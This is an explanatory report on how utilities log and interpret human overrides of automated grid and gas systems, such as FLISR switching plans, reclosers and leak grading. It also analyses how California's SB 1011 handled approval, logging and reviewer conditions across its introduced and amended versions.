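# Human override of high-risk automated decision systems in utilities, and override rates as a safety signal

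## What counts as a human override, and what an override rate measures

Electric and gas utilities use software to recommend which switches to operate after a fault, how much pressure to hold in a pipeline, which trees to cut first and where to send a repair crew. Some of these programs act without waiting for human approval. An automated decision system (ADS) is software of this kind, which issues a score, classification, recommendation or action to assist or replace a human decision. A human override happens when a person rejects, changes, postpones or replaces the system's output, or disables the system. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs that a person could have overridden in the same period. The reason to monitor the rate is that a change in it may give early warning that a system no longer performs as it did when the utility came to rely on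 it.

A power line fault gives a simple example of an override. A branch falls across a feeder, the local line that carries power from a substation to customers. A circuit breaker opens, and a few thousand homes lose power. Control room operators monitor and operate remote equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A program for fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) runs alongside it and works out where the fault is and which switches would restore power to customers on the undamaged parts of the line. The program proposes connecting those customers to feeder B. The operator overrides the proposal and picks feeder C, knowing that a crew is about to take part of feeder B out of service.

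Oracle's *Generating a Switch Plan with FLISR in Manual Mode*, a page from the manual for one such program, describes the sequence. FLISR finishes its analysis and lists its solutions. The operator inspects them, keeps the default or adjusts it, and tells the program to generate a switching plan. The operator then reviews the plan and either works through the steps one at a time or lets FLISR execute all of them after a confirmation prompt. An approval step is a point where an output cannot take effect until a person accepts it. This sequence has at least two, one before FLISR generates the plan and one before the plan runs.

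A setting determines whether there is an approval step. According to Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode*, the operator must execute the restoration solution in manual mode, while the program generates and executes the switching itself in automatic mode. Alabama Power has a similar choice with another vendor's product. T&D World's *Alabama Power’s Distribution System Advancements* describes a closed-loop mode, which restores customers through automated devices, and an advisory mode, which only recommends plans.

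### The systems utilities run

Fault restoration is one of many uses, and the list has grown quickly. In 2024, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities* (Slate, Parisot and colleagues) still described the sector as trying out AI techniques in pilot programs, but it also cited a tool that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Californian utility, used to model the health of its transformers.

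*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Idaho National Laboratory, describes several uses of AI in the power industry. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure and has reportedly prevented 536 outages that way, though that figure depends on a judgment about which outages would otherwise have happened. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage reports and matches them with system data. Southern California Edison has a chatbot for the engineers who run its telecommunications network. Other utilities use cameras to detect wildfires. Stewart and colleagues add that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimization, so most of these tools advise a person who then acts.

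ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Texas grid operator's tools for forecasting how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw. The forecasts cover the next two hours, day and week, and are updated hourly. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) notes that PG&E has begun using AI to help read inspection images and has sensors that monitor lines continuously. The company also plans to use machine-learning models of asset health to guide repair and replacement, under a wildfire plan that the state regulator Energy Safety (2026) approved in February.

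All of this concerns electricity. High-risk systems are those on which a law imposes stricter duties because their errors could endanger people or supply. California and the European Union define them differently, so whether a given system counts as high-risk depends on which law applies.

### Which acts belong in the count

The operator who chose feeder C modified the plan. She could also have rejected it and sent someone to patrol the line first, replaced it with one she wrote from scratch, or deferred it until the crew on feeder B called in. Deferral is hard to count because every review takes some time, and someone has to decide when waiting becomes an override. Ten minutes might be long for a restoration plan, while a month's postponement could be ordinary scheduling for a program that ranks trees for cutting.

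A person can also disable the system. In Oracle's program, an operator can disable FLISR on a single device, and if that device is a circuit breaker, FLISR is also disabled on every device downstream of it on a radial feeder (one with a single source of supply). One click may therefore prevent dozens of future outputs, which are then missing from both the override count and the output count. Logging the hours of disablement separately makes more sense than counting the click as one override. The list of disabled devices also includes those that FLISR excludes because someone has suppressed their automatic reclosing or because a calculated SCADA signal triggers the exclusion, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone objected to what FLISR proposed.

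Entering a manual value is a milder form of override. An operator types in a pressure or a load to replace a sensor's reading, and the software computes from that figure. The program keeps running and nobody has rejected an output, but a person has replaced part of the system's input. Ordinary settings are not overrides, because the operator chooses them before there is any output to override. For example, Oracle's *Using the Suggested Switching Tool* describes a setting that shapes the plan in advance by limiting the program to switches that the control room can operate remotely.

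Customer appeals and automatic safety trips can look like overrides but are not. A customer who disputes a disconnection notice has no power to change the output. If an employee then reverses the decision, that reversal is the override. An automatic safety trip involves no human judgment at the time. PG&E's fast-trip settings, which Filsinger Energy Partners track, rapidly cut power to a line when equipment detects conditions that could start a fire. If such a trip interrupts a plan that FLISR is carrying out, one automated system has stopped another. A routine approval is not an override either, but it belongs in the denominator of the override rate.

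Software can also use the word "override" for accepting a plan. Oracle's *FLISR Automatic Mode with Violations* says that the user must "apply an override" to generate a restoration plan that would break a voltage or loading limit. The user has then accepted the program's plan despite its warning, but an analyst who searched the logs for "override" would count this as a rejection.

Override counts miss some real overrides, including late corrections. According to Oracle's *Executing FLISR in Automatic Mode*, the operator can view the plan during automatic execution but cannot edit it, and may add steps only afterwards. If the utility counts only what happens at the approval step, it misses those added steps. Corrections can also come much later. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data going into its dispatch software, and that some of these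 could go unnoticed for more than six months. If an output from January is corrected in July, the correction will not appear in January's figures unless someone adds it later.

The other kind is the silent workaround. For example, a dispatcher who distrusts the program's choice of crew accepts it on the screen and then phones a different crew, so the log shows an approval. An operator who thinks a battery forecast is too high can keep more reserve on hand and leave the forecast unchanged, without even making a phone call.

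Managers can discourage overrides even when staff have the formal authority to make them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reserves the word "operator" for a trained person with enough authority to override the system. It describes a program that Poland's employment service ran from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A utility operator looking at an unsafe switching plan has much stronger grounds to object than a job adviser does. Still, a utility manager may also dislike explaining overrides, and operators would then likely record fewer of them and make more phone calls instead.

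### What to divide by

Even a complete count of overrides gives very different rates depending on the denominator. According to Oracle, FLISR in automatic mode executes a plan by itself if it detects no overload and otherwise holds the plan for an operator to review, so operators see only the difficult plans.

In an invented example, a utility has 1,000 faults in a year. The system produces a clean plan for 900 of them and a plan with an overload for the other 100. Operators would change 1% of the clean plans and 20% of the overload plans. In manual mode they review every plan and override 9 + 20 = 29, a rate of 2.9%. In automatic mode they review only the 100 overload plans and override 20, which is 20% of reviewed outputs but 2% of all outputs. Switching to automatic mode therefore raises the rate about sevenfold if it is measured against reviewed outputs, or lowers it by nearly a third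 if it is measured against all outputs, even though the plans and the operators' judgment are the same. Under the definition given at the start, 20% is the right figure because the other 900 plans took effect before anyone could stop them.

Scoring programs raise a further difficulty because most of their outputs recommend no action. Suppose a model scores 10,000 transformers in a month and recommends work on 500. Engineers check all 500 and a sample of 500 others. They cancel 40 of the recommended jobs and find 10 transformers in the sample that need work.

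| Denominator | Overrides | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Reviewed outputs | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Outputs that called for action | 40 | 500 | 8% |

A maintenance manager would probably ask for the last figure, the share of the work list that the engineers rejected. But it leaves out the 10 bad transformers that the model had passed, and those are the dangerous errors. The definition allows the first figure, 0.5%, because an engineer could in principle have opened any of the 10,000 scores, but that figure mostly reflects how few scores anyone looked at. A utility that reports an override rate should report the counts alongside it.

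### Baseline and drift

A single override rate means little without a baseline to compare it with. The baseline is the performance and override rate that a utility records in a reference period, such as the first year of live use. Drift is a lasting change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, its surroundings or the system itself. A temporary drop in performance during a storm is not drift.

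New equipment is a common cause. Stewart and colleagues note that a data center's load follows computing demand, while older loads followed the weather and the time of day. A forecasting model trained on data from before the data center arrived has learned the wrong patterns for predicting its load. ERCOT reports that its models need continuous tuning because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast.

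A change in the weather can make a system less reliable even when no new equipment has been installed. A program that ranks trees by how quickly they grow towards the line may work well through several wet years, then miss the danger in a drought, when trees stop growing and start to die and fall. A software update changes the system itself. For example, if a vendor lowers the threshold at which an image-reading tool flags a cracked insulator, the number of flags may double overnight even though the insulators haven't changed.

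Stale map data is probably the most mundane cause. A crew moves a switch, nobody updates the geographic database, and months later FLISR proposes to close a switch that is no longer there. NEMA's *Integrating a Fault Location Isolation and Restoration System into an Outage Management*, an article critical of centralized systems, notes that these systems are not reliable until this database is cleaned up. The database then goes out of date again as crews keep rebuilding the network.

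Drift is a change in performance, and a change in the override rate is at best a symptom of it. In the example above, the switch from manual to automatic mode changed the rate substantially without any drift, because it changed the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard cases that reached the operators). Small changes in the rate may also be due to chance, which statistical tests can assess.

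### From error rate to override rate

Simple arithmetic connects the override rate to the thing a utility wants to know, which is how often the system is wrong. Every output that a person could override is either wrong or right. Reviewers override some share of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and some share of the right ones (the false-override rate). Therefore:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

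An output is "wrong" here if a reviewer with all the facts would have changed it. For a switching plan, those facts may emerge only days later. The catch rate also includes overrides that don't fix the error, such as when an operator replaces one bad plan with another.

With an error rate of 4%, a catch rate of 80% and a false-override rate of 2%, the override rate is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0512, or 5.12%. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, 400 are wrong; the operators catch 320 of them and miss 80. They also override 192 of the 9,600 correct outputs. So even with a false-override rate of only 2%, more than a third of their 512 overrides are mistakes.

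The override rate alone does not determine the error rate, because an error rate of 8% with a catch rate of 41% and the same false-override rate also gives exactly 5.12%. The second system makes errors twice as often, and its operators catch about half as large a share of them, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Operators miss 472 of its 800 wrong outputs, compared with 80 in the first system.

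## California's SB 1011 as introduced: approval, override, logging and monitoring

On February 10, 2026, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011. The bill would have let qualified utility staff override any ADS, and it would have barred every high-risk ADS from acting until a person approved its output. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that McNerney's earlier bill on AI in critical infrastructure, SB 833, had stalled in the Assembly. SB 833 covered state agencies that run or control access to critical infrastructure, according to *Energy* (2026), the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 1011. SB 1011 instead covered the utilities themselves, and unions that represent their engineers and field workers backed it.

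None of the duties in the introduced bill became law. In April the Senate replaced them with an instruction to the state's utility regulator to write standards for AI models. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces that version with later changes. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that McNerney had the amended bill moved to the inactive file on May 28. The introduced version is still useful because it is a detailed attempt to require human oversight of nearly every automated decision a utility makes.

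### Who and what the bill covered

The bill applied to private electric and gas companies such as PG&E and to publicly owned utilities. According to the digest of the introduced bill in CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026), it covered only utilities that use an ADS to map, design, configure, operate, maintain or oversee electrical or gas infrastructure. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) would have supervised the private companies, and the California Energy Commission would have supervised the public ones. A private company that violated a CPUC order under the bill would have committed a crime. A public utility would have had to certify its compliance each year to its own governing board and to the Energy Commission.

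According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) analysis for an April 13 hearing, the bill defined an ADS as a computational process whose simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces "human discretionary decision-making" and materially affects people. The definition excluded spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, tools that manage logins and access, calculators, and databases.

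Most of this wording came from an existing California law that requires an inventory of the high-risk systems state agencies use. That law, as quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, covers a process "derived from" machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. SB 1011, according to the energy committee, covered a computational process "including one derived from" those techniques. Under that wording, a device that follows a fixed rule can be an ADS even if it was never trained on data.

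The inventory law treats systems as high-risk if they help decide who gets housing, a job, credit or health care. SB 1011 replaced those decisions with a list of utility functions. The energy committee's summary lists SCADA and control room actions as separate items, but they make sense only as one, so the table joins them. The examples are invented.

| High-risk function | Example of an output |
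|---|---|
| Creating or changing records that operators or engineers use, such as map layers, asset registers and configuration logs | A proposal to move a gas main on the map |
| Issuing, filling in or prioritizing operational actions such as switching, fault isolation, load transfers and gas-flow changes | A plan to restore customers through feeder B |
| Prioritizing safety-critical or wildfire decisions, including line shutoffs, tree clearance and the grading of gas leaks | A ranking of the trees to cut first |
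| Recommending whether or when to send emergency or field crews | Advice to send a crew tomorrow morning instead of tonight |
| Generating, prioritizing or recommending SCADA or control room actions that alter operating states | A new pressure setting for a compressor |
| Creating or changing safety-critical data that governs operations | A higher pressure limit for a stretch of pipe |

Nearly all the switching, tree-ranking and record-keeping software that utilities run would have fallen under one of these, but generative AI often might not have. McNerney defended the bill by pointing out that AI can hallucinate. The energy committee's main example of generative AI at a Californian utility is a tool that searches the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant's files to help prepare federal filings. That tool would probably have been outside the list unless its output went into records that engineers work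 from.

### Override for every system, approval for high-risk ones

The bill required utilities to maintain a process for qualified staff to override or change the output of any ADS, high-risk or not. For a high-risk ADS, a person also had to review and approve the outcome before the utility could use it.

An approval requirement and a right to override differ in what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a program produces a new tree-cutting schedule on a Friday while the forester who checks it is on leave. If she has only a right to override, the contractors start on the new schedule on Monday, but if the law requires her approval, they keep to the old one until she returns. A late approval could therefore postpone urgent work even though nobody objected to it.

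Mandatory approval would have made the override rate simpler to calculate. A program like FLISR would have had to run in manual mode, with a person approving or overriding every high-risk output, so the denominator would have been the total number of those outputs.

According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, SB 1011 prohibited high-risk systems that "can independently execute actions or update records". Read literally, that wording covers what software is able to do, so the bill might have ruled out any program with an automatic mode, even if the control room kept that mode switched off.

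The energy committee's staff read the bill as requiring approval for every output. If a program scores 10,000 trees a month, that suggests a forester would have to approve all 10,000 scores. At two minutes each, this would take about 333 hours a month, or the full-time work of two people. A utility would surely have argued that the outcome requiring approval was the ranked list as a whole. One click would then approve all 10,000 scores, and an override rate based on those clicks would provide almost no information about how well the program ranks trees.

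The bill also required a licensed engineer to approve any engineering decision produced by a high-risk ADS. It defined engineering decisions as decisions, recommendations or configuration changes that affect the design, operation, maintenance or configuration of infrastructure and that a licensed engineer must perform or may have to review under the state's Professional Engineers Act. Raising the pressure limit of a pipe would probably qualify, but choosing feeder C over feeder B during a storm probably would not, since control room operators ordinarily make that choice.

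### A gas map correction in staging

A hypothetical case shows how the duties fit together. A gas utility's software compares its digital map with scanned construction drawings. The map shows a steel main under the east side of a street, but a 1974 drawing shows a plastic main under the west side. The software proposes correcting both the location and the material on the map. A wrong correction to either could be dangerous, because crews use the map to mark pipes before anyone digs, and engineers consider the material when deciding how much pressure a pipe can hold.

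The software changes a map that people use in operations, so it is high-risk. Before using it on the live map, the utility would have to file a safety plan with the CPUC. The utility would also have to give the affected unions a copy, either on filing or within 15 days of a request. BillTrack50's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists the plan's contents as the model, its training data and limitations, tests for bias, cybersecurity and the means of human override. The list comes from a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence of what the bill required.

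The bill next required a staging mode, in which people had to audit and approve all changes before the system could go into operation. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications says this would last 18 months or a period set by the regulator. BillTrack50's machine-written summary calls 18 months a minimum, which would let the regulator lengthen the trial but not shorten it. The summary also mentions separate storage for proposed changes and a way to roll them back. If that is right, the live records would stay unchanged while a proposal awaited approval.

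Neither summary specifies whether an approved correction could reach the live map during those 18 months. If it could not, a known error might stay in the map for more than a year. A mapping technician who concluded from the old drawing that the map was wrong would presumably correct it by hand. The software would have been useful, but the record would show only a manual edit.

Staging could have produced a good baseline, since people would have checked every output over a long period. Suppose the software proposes 6,000 corrections and technicians override 480, a rate of 8%. A second team then audits all 6,000 without seeing the technicians' decisions. It finds 300 wrong proposals, 240 of which the technicians had overridden, so the software's error rate is 5% and the technicians' catch rate is 80%. The technicians also overrode 240 of the 5,700 correct proposals, a false-override rate of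 4.2%.

After the software goes live, the override rate falls to 5%. The software may have improved, since an error rate of about 1% with the same reviewers would produce that override rate. But the error rate could also have stayed at 5% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 20%, because technicians who have seen thousands of good proposals have stopped opening the drawings. The utility could distinguish between these explanations only by continuing the second audit on at least a sample of proposals. The committee's summary mentions auditing during staging but does not describe an independent second check at any stage.

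Eighteen months is also an awkward length for a trial of a seasonal tool. A wildfire tool's trial would cover one summer and autumn if it began in January, but two summers if it began in June. The season hardly matters for the gas map, but if the utility started with the neighborhoods that had the best drawings, its baseline would come from easy cases.

### Review and the log

After staging, each correction would still need approval. The technician in the example finds repair records from two houses on the street, which confirm that the main runs under the west side but list it as steel. She accepts the new location and rejects the new material. This counts as an override because she changed the output, even though half of it was right. If the material affects the pressure limit, a licensed engineer may have to settle that part. The proposal would then have two reviewers and possibly two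 conflicting entries, so the utility would need a rule for counting it once.

According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the bill required a log of all ADS actions with "specified data", but the committee's summary does not list the fields. For systems that change records, the utility also had to keep an audit trail of all changes and of human review for a number of years that the summary does not specify, and show it to the regulator on request. BillTrack50 calls this a "provenance log" of the system's actions and people's interactions with it.

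The table compares the data fields needed for an override rate with those mentioned in the official summaries. Fields marked "Not listed" are missing from the summaries but may still have been among the data the bill specified.

| Log field | What it is for | In the official summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, including rejected ones | The denominator | In part: "all ADS actions" |
| Whether a person could have stopped the output | Removing outputs that nobody could override | Not listed |
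| The reviewer's decision: accept, reject, change, replace or defer | The numerator | In part: human review, for systems that change records |
| Times of the output and the decision | Telling a deferral from an ordinary wait | Not listed |
| The reviewer's reason | Telling an error from a preference | Not listed |
| Software version and type of case | Comparing like with like against the baseline | Not listed |
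| Whether the output later proved right | The error rate and the catch rate | Not listed |
| Hours during which staff disabled the system | Finding outputs that never appeared | Not listed |

The top three rows are enough to calculate an override rate, and the rest help to interpret it. The top row refers to "actions", but when a technician rejects a correction, the map stays as it was, so a programmer might reasonably conclude that there is no action to log. That log would contain the approvals and omit the overrides. For a useful rate, the utility would have to log each proposal when the software makes it, before anyone approves or rejects it.

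### Incident reports, monitoring and the annual report

Suppose the technician had approved the plastic pipe, and a year later a crew dug up the street and found steel. Under the bill, the utility would have had to report the mistake within 24 hours of discovering it, because reportable events included incorrect updates to maps or asset registers with implications for safety or reliability. They also included outages that affected more than 500 customers, equipment damage or failure, safety hazards, mis-switching, erroneous configuration changes and breaches of data integrity, wherever a high-risk ADS had caused or contributed to the event.

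A root-cause report had to follow within 30 days of the event, according to CalMatters, though the 24-hour limit ran from discovery. If the event is the wrong map entry, the deadline passed eleven months before anyone knew of the error. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, and counting the 30 days from discovery would have avoided it.

The energy committee's staff doubted that these reports would add much. Private utilities must already notify the CPUC of certain critical incidents, such as those involving a death, a hospital admission or significant property damage. They have two hours to do so during working hours and four hours outside them, compared with 24 hours under the bill. The staff have a point about accidents, but the bill's list also included errors that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the wrong pipe material, which the existing triggers the staff describe would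 not obviously catch.

Such reports would also have helped interpret the override rate. If a high-risk output causes harm after a person approved it, the reviewer missed an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of missed errors, though probably a low one, since most wrong map entries cause no harm for years.

The bill's monitoring duty is the part most relevant to drift. According to CalMatters, a utility had to "continuously monitor" its high-risk systems and submit an annual report "with certain information". The energy committee's summary omits both duties. The official summaries don't specify what a utility had to monitor for or what the report had to contain, including whether it had to cover overrides, error rates or any departure from a baseline.

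The technician's correction to the gas map would probably have entered the audit trail, where the CPUC could have asked to see it. It is unknown whether the annual report to the CPUC would also have included the correction, as part of a count, a rate or a description.

### Devices that act before anyone can approve

The energy committee's staff objected most strongly to the bill's scope. They concluded that its definition of a high-risk ADS would cover automatic reclosers, automatic gas shut-off valves, wildfire modeling and SCADA systems. Most of these involve no generative AI, and utilities have used some of them for many years. It was unclear whether the bill applied to systems already in operation. If it did, a utility might have had to put its existing safety equipment through 18 months of staging before using it again.

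The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the requirements "a de-facto ban" on those utilities' use of ADS. It objected that the bill exempted spam filters and firewalls but not grid management platforms or reclosers. San Diego Gas & Electric and Southern California Gas also opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it.

A recloser is a switch on a power line with its own sensor and controller. When a branch blows against the wires, the current surges and the recloser opens within a fraction of a second, cutting the power. It waits briefly and closes again. If the branch has fallen clear, the current is normal, the recloser stays closed, and customers notice only a flicker. If the current surges again, the recloser reopens. After a set number of attempts, it stays open until someone has checked the line. The recloser tests whether a fault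 is temporary by restoring power and measuring the current, although the energy committee describes it as sensing that the fault is temporary.

Nobody can approve the opening in time. If an operator took a minute to read an alarm and click, enough current could flow through the branch to burn equipment or start a fire. In practice, a circuit breaker farther up the line would trip first, but that breaker is also automatic, and the same definition might well have covered it.

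A recloser replaces a decision that a line worker once made after driving out to look, and the high-risk list named fault isolation. McNerney could have replied that a recloser follows fixed settings, so it doesn't make discretionary decisions, and that it issues no score or recommendation. That is a fair reading of half the definition, but with criminal penalties at stake, a utility would not have wanted to rely on such a narrow reading. The objection is weaker for SCADA as a whole, because a screen that displays voltages recommends nothing, and the item on the list makes more sense as a reference to software that recommends SCADA commands.

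The objection is also weaker for reclosing than for opening. Leaving a line without power for another hour is a nuisance, and can be worse for someone who depends on a medical device at home, but there is time for a person to approve reclosing. Waiting can even be safer, because restoring power to a line that still touches a dry branch may throw sparks. Utilities turn off automatic reclosing on some lines during fire season for this reason. Gas shut-off valves are similar. Closing them in response to a pressure change or an earthquake sensor's signal cannot wait for approval, but reopening them can, and a crew has to make sure the gas is safe to restore anyway. A law that required approval only for restoring service would have avoided much of the staff's criticism, but it would have made outages longer.

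Instead of requiring approval, a utility might be able to track when staff disable these devices. For a device this fast, disabling it may be the only override people can carry out. As with FLISR, the utility would have to count the hours each device is disabled, since one recloser may be off for an afternoon and another for five months.

A hypothetical utility with 1,000 reclosers disables reclosing on 300 of them for 150 days of fire season, which adds up to 1,080,000 hours. Crews disable it 2,000 times for six hours each to keep lines from re-energizing while they work on them, which adds 12,000 hours. Engineers also disable it on ten malfunctioning devices for 30 days each, which adds 7,200 hours. Only this last figure reflects distrust, and it is less than 1% of the total. Ten extra days of fire season would add 72,000 hours, ten times as many as the malfunctioning devices.

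A count of disablements would therefore be useful only if staff recorded the reason each time. Even then, it would miss every device that malfunctioned unnoticed. It also would not resolve the legal objection, because the bill required approval of the outcome beforehand, which a count cannot replace.

Checking reclosers after they act would work better. An engineer approves in advance how much current opens the switch, how long the device waits before reclosing it and how many times it tries. The device then acts by itself and stores its measurements, which someone reviews the next morning. If a utility's reclosers operate 3,000 times in a year and reviewers find that 60 of those operations were wrong, the error rate is 2%. The bill's log of all automated decision system actions could have supplied the records for such a review.

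## SB 1011 as amended: conditions for a real review

In April 2026, McNerney agreed to replace nearly all of SB 1011's direct duties with an order to the CPUC to adopt standards by January 1, 2028 for how private electric and gas companies use AI models. Each company would have had to file a plan showing that it met the standards. The April version also set four conditions for the staff who review a model's outputs, to keep their approval from becoming a formality. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed those conditions in May, and the full Senate never voted on the bill.

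### From duties on utilities to an order to the regulator

The change began with an objection that the introduced bill would cover reclosers and other old safety equipment. Staff of the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications suggested that the CPUC instead set standards covering which models a utility uses, which jobs they affect and how the utility protects safety. Their list did not mention human review. A week later, the agreed amendments required human review and included the four conditions, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee.

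The amendments also changed the bill's scope from ADS to AI models. In the text GovBuddy reproduces, an AI model is a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence physical or virtual environments. A recloser that compares the current with a fixed setting probably infers nothing, while a program that learned to rank trees from past failures clearly does. FLISR is harder to classify because it works out a new plan for each fault but may use rules that engineers wrote by hand.

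| Subject | Introduced, February 10 | Amended, April 22 | Amended, May 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A process for overriding any ADS | Reviewers may reject, modify or defer | Not mentioned |
| Approval | A person approves every high-risk output | CPUC sets rules, with three kinds of model named | CPUC sets rules for high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important uses |
| Reviewers | Qualified staff; a licensed engineer for engineering decisions | Four conditions | No conditions |
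| Number of reviewers | No rule in the official summaries | Workforce plan must show enough | Utility must keep enough, as the CPUC determines |
| Log of the system's actions | Yes | No | No |
| Continuous monitoring and annual report | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports within 24 hours | Yes | No | No |
| Staging mode | 18 months, or as the regulator decides | No | No |
| Filing with the regulator | Safety plan before use | Plan showing compliance | Plan showing compliance |
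| Unions | 180 days' notice of systems that change jobs | Consulted on the plans | Consulted on the plans |

The April amendments left no duty to monitor or report overrides in the bill. The CPUC could have requested any records it needed to check compliance, but a utility that had never logged its overrides would have had none to provide. The CPUC could still have required utilities to log overrides, because the bill's list of standards was a minimum and its stated aims included "auditable" use of AI. Whether anyone would have calculated an override rate therefore depended on a proceeding that might not have finished until the end of 2027.

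### Reviewers who know the work

The April conditions are still a useful checklist for judging whether an override rate is meaningful. In an invented example, a gas utility's AI model grades reported leaks by urgency, and a reviewer accepts or changes each grade. In one season the model grades 1,000 leaks and gets 100 wrong. Good reviewers override 80 of the wrong grades and, by mistake, 18 of the 900 right ones. The total is 98 overrides, a rate of 9.8%.

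The bill required reviewers to have expertise in the operational area the model affects. An electricity dispatcher with twenty years' experience would not qualify to grade gas leaks. A utility could document this expertise with training records and years of fieldwork, but a test would be better evidence. The utility could give each reviewer the records of fifty old leaks whose true urgency later became clear and count how many they grade correctly.

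The override rate may stay the same even when reviewers lack expertise. Suppose the utility moves the work to staff who have never investigated a leak. They override 44 of the wrong grades and 54 of the right ones, again 98 in total. The rate is still 9.8%, but the number of wrong grades that get through rises from 20 to 56.

### Enough information, time and data

Reviewers also needed enough information, time and access to data to "meaningfully evaluate" the output. The utility could keep a copy of what the reviewer saw and record which files she opened and how long she took. Time alone proves little, since a window can stay open while the reviewer is on the phone.

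The reviewer also needs some information that the model did not use. If they both rely on a map that puts the gas main on the wrong side of the street, the leak will seem far from any house, and she will agree with a grade that is too low. A crew's gas readings from the street could reveal the mistake. The condition mentions access to data but does not require an independent source, so a utility might have met it by showing the reviewer the model's own inputs.

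Lack of time usually lowers the override rate. With thirty seconds for each leak, reviewers might override only 20 of the wrong grades and 5 of the right ones. The rate falls to 2.5%, and anyone who looked only at that figure would think the model had improved, even though its error rate is still 10%. But hurried reviewers can also defer grades they have no time to judge. If they defer another 150, and the utility counts deferrals as overrides, the override rate for the same model rises to 17.5%.

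### Authority to reject, modify or defer

The amended bill required that reviewers keep "unimpeded authority" to reject, modify or defer a recommendation without adverse consequences for themselves. A written policy, which any utility can produce, would be less convincing evidence of this than data on how often supervisors reversed overrides and whether the staff who overrode the model most often got worse appraisals or shifts than their colleagues.

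When this condition fails, reviewers may turn to silent workarounds. In the leak example, reviewers who fear trouble still spot 80 wrong grades but record only 30 of them. For the other 50, they accept the grade, then phone the crew and tell them to hurry. They also challenge the model more cautiously, overriding only 5 correct grades. The recorded override rate drops to 3.5%, although crews arrive about as quickly as before. The utility could detect this by comparing arrival times with grades, since crews would keep arriving within the hour at leaks marked as able to wait.

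The bill's protection against adverse consequences for overriding did not distinguish between punishing a person for an override and acting on a record of overrides that turned out to be wrong. Someone who repeatedly downgrades dangerous leaks has to be retrained or moved, and she may well regard that as an adverse consequence. The CPUC would have had to draw the distinction itself.

### Workflows and targets that discourage rejection

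The last condition prohibited any workflow design, performance metric or operational pressure that made rejection "functionally impractical". To show compliance, a utility could measure how long reviewers take to accept and to reject an output, and list every target that they and their managers must meet.

If accepting a leak grade took one click, but changing it took about fifteen minutes for a form and a supervisor's signature, the 98 overrides would require 24.5 hours of paperwork. That would surely deter some of them, but a utility could argue that fifteen minutes is inconvenient rather than impractical. The wording sets a high threshold for a violation, so many designs that reduce overrides would probably have complied.

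The override rate is most misleading when pressure on reviewers rises and falls with the workload. In a hard freeze, leaks become more frequent and the data includes patterns the model was not trained on, so it gets 200 grades in 1,000 wrong instead of 100. The overloaded reviewers override 70 of the wrong grades and 8 of the right ones. The override rate falls from 9.8% to 7.8% while the error rate doubles. A utility that checks the model only when overrides rise would not check it during the freeze.

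The condition covered only pressure against rejecting grades, and nothing else in the April text addressed incentives to reject them. If reviewers were paid a bonus for every error they found, they would start to override doubtful grades, and the override rate would rise with no change in the model.

### Enough people to do the reviewing

A separate clause in the April version required a utility's workforce plan to show enough staff in each reviewing job that understaffing would not make review "nominal". For example, if a model issues 12,000 outputs a month and a proper review of each takes six minutes, the utility needs 1,200 hours of review a month, or ten reviewers at 120 hours each. Records of vacancies, overtime and queue length would show whether it had them.

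With only six reviewers, the utility can shorten each review, with the effects described above, or let a queue build up. A queue changes which outputs count toward the override rate. Suppose reviewers override 2% of the 9,000 easy outputs and 14% of the 3,000 hard ones. Ten reviewers would record 180 + 420 = 600 overrides, a rate of 5%. Six reviewers can handle only 7,200 outputs, and if they start with the easy ones, they record 144 overrides, a rate of 2%, while all the hard ones remain in the queue.

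### What the May amendments removed

All four conditions are gone from the May 18 text, including the authority to reject, modify or defer. The CPUC would still have had to set requirements for human review and approval, and for where that review takes place, but it could have decided for itself what a reviewer needs.

The amended bill kept the staffing requirement but changed it. Utilities would have had to keep staffing levels sufficient for meaningful review, "as determined by the commission". This was stricter in that a utility would have had to employ the people, not just plan for them, but weaker in that the CPUC could have accepted a low number.

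The April version required rules on human review for three kinds of model: those that make or carry out operational decisions without a mandatory approval step, those whose recommendations the utility has set to take effect automatically, and those whose actions could foreseeably cause physical harm, an outage or an effect on public safety. The May version replaced this list with any use of AI that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or would have a "material operational impact", without defining those terms. The April wording was easier to apply. If FLISR counts as an AI model, the April list would clearly have covered it once it was switched to automatic mode, while under the May wording the CPUC would first have had to decide what counts as material.

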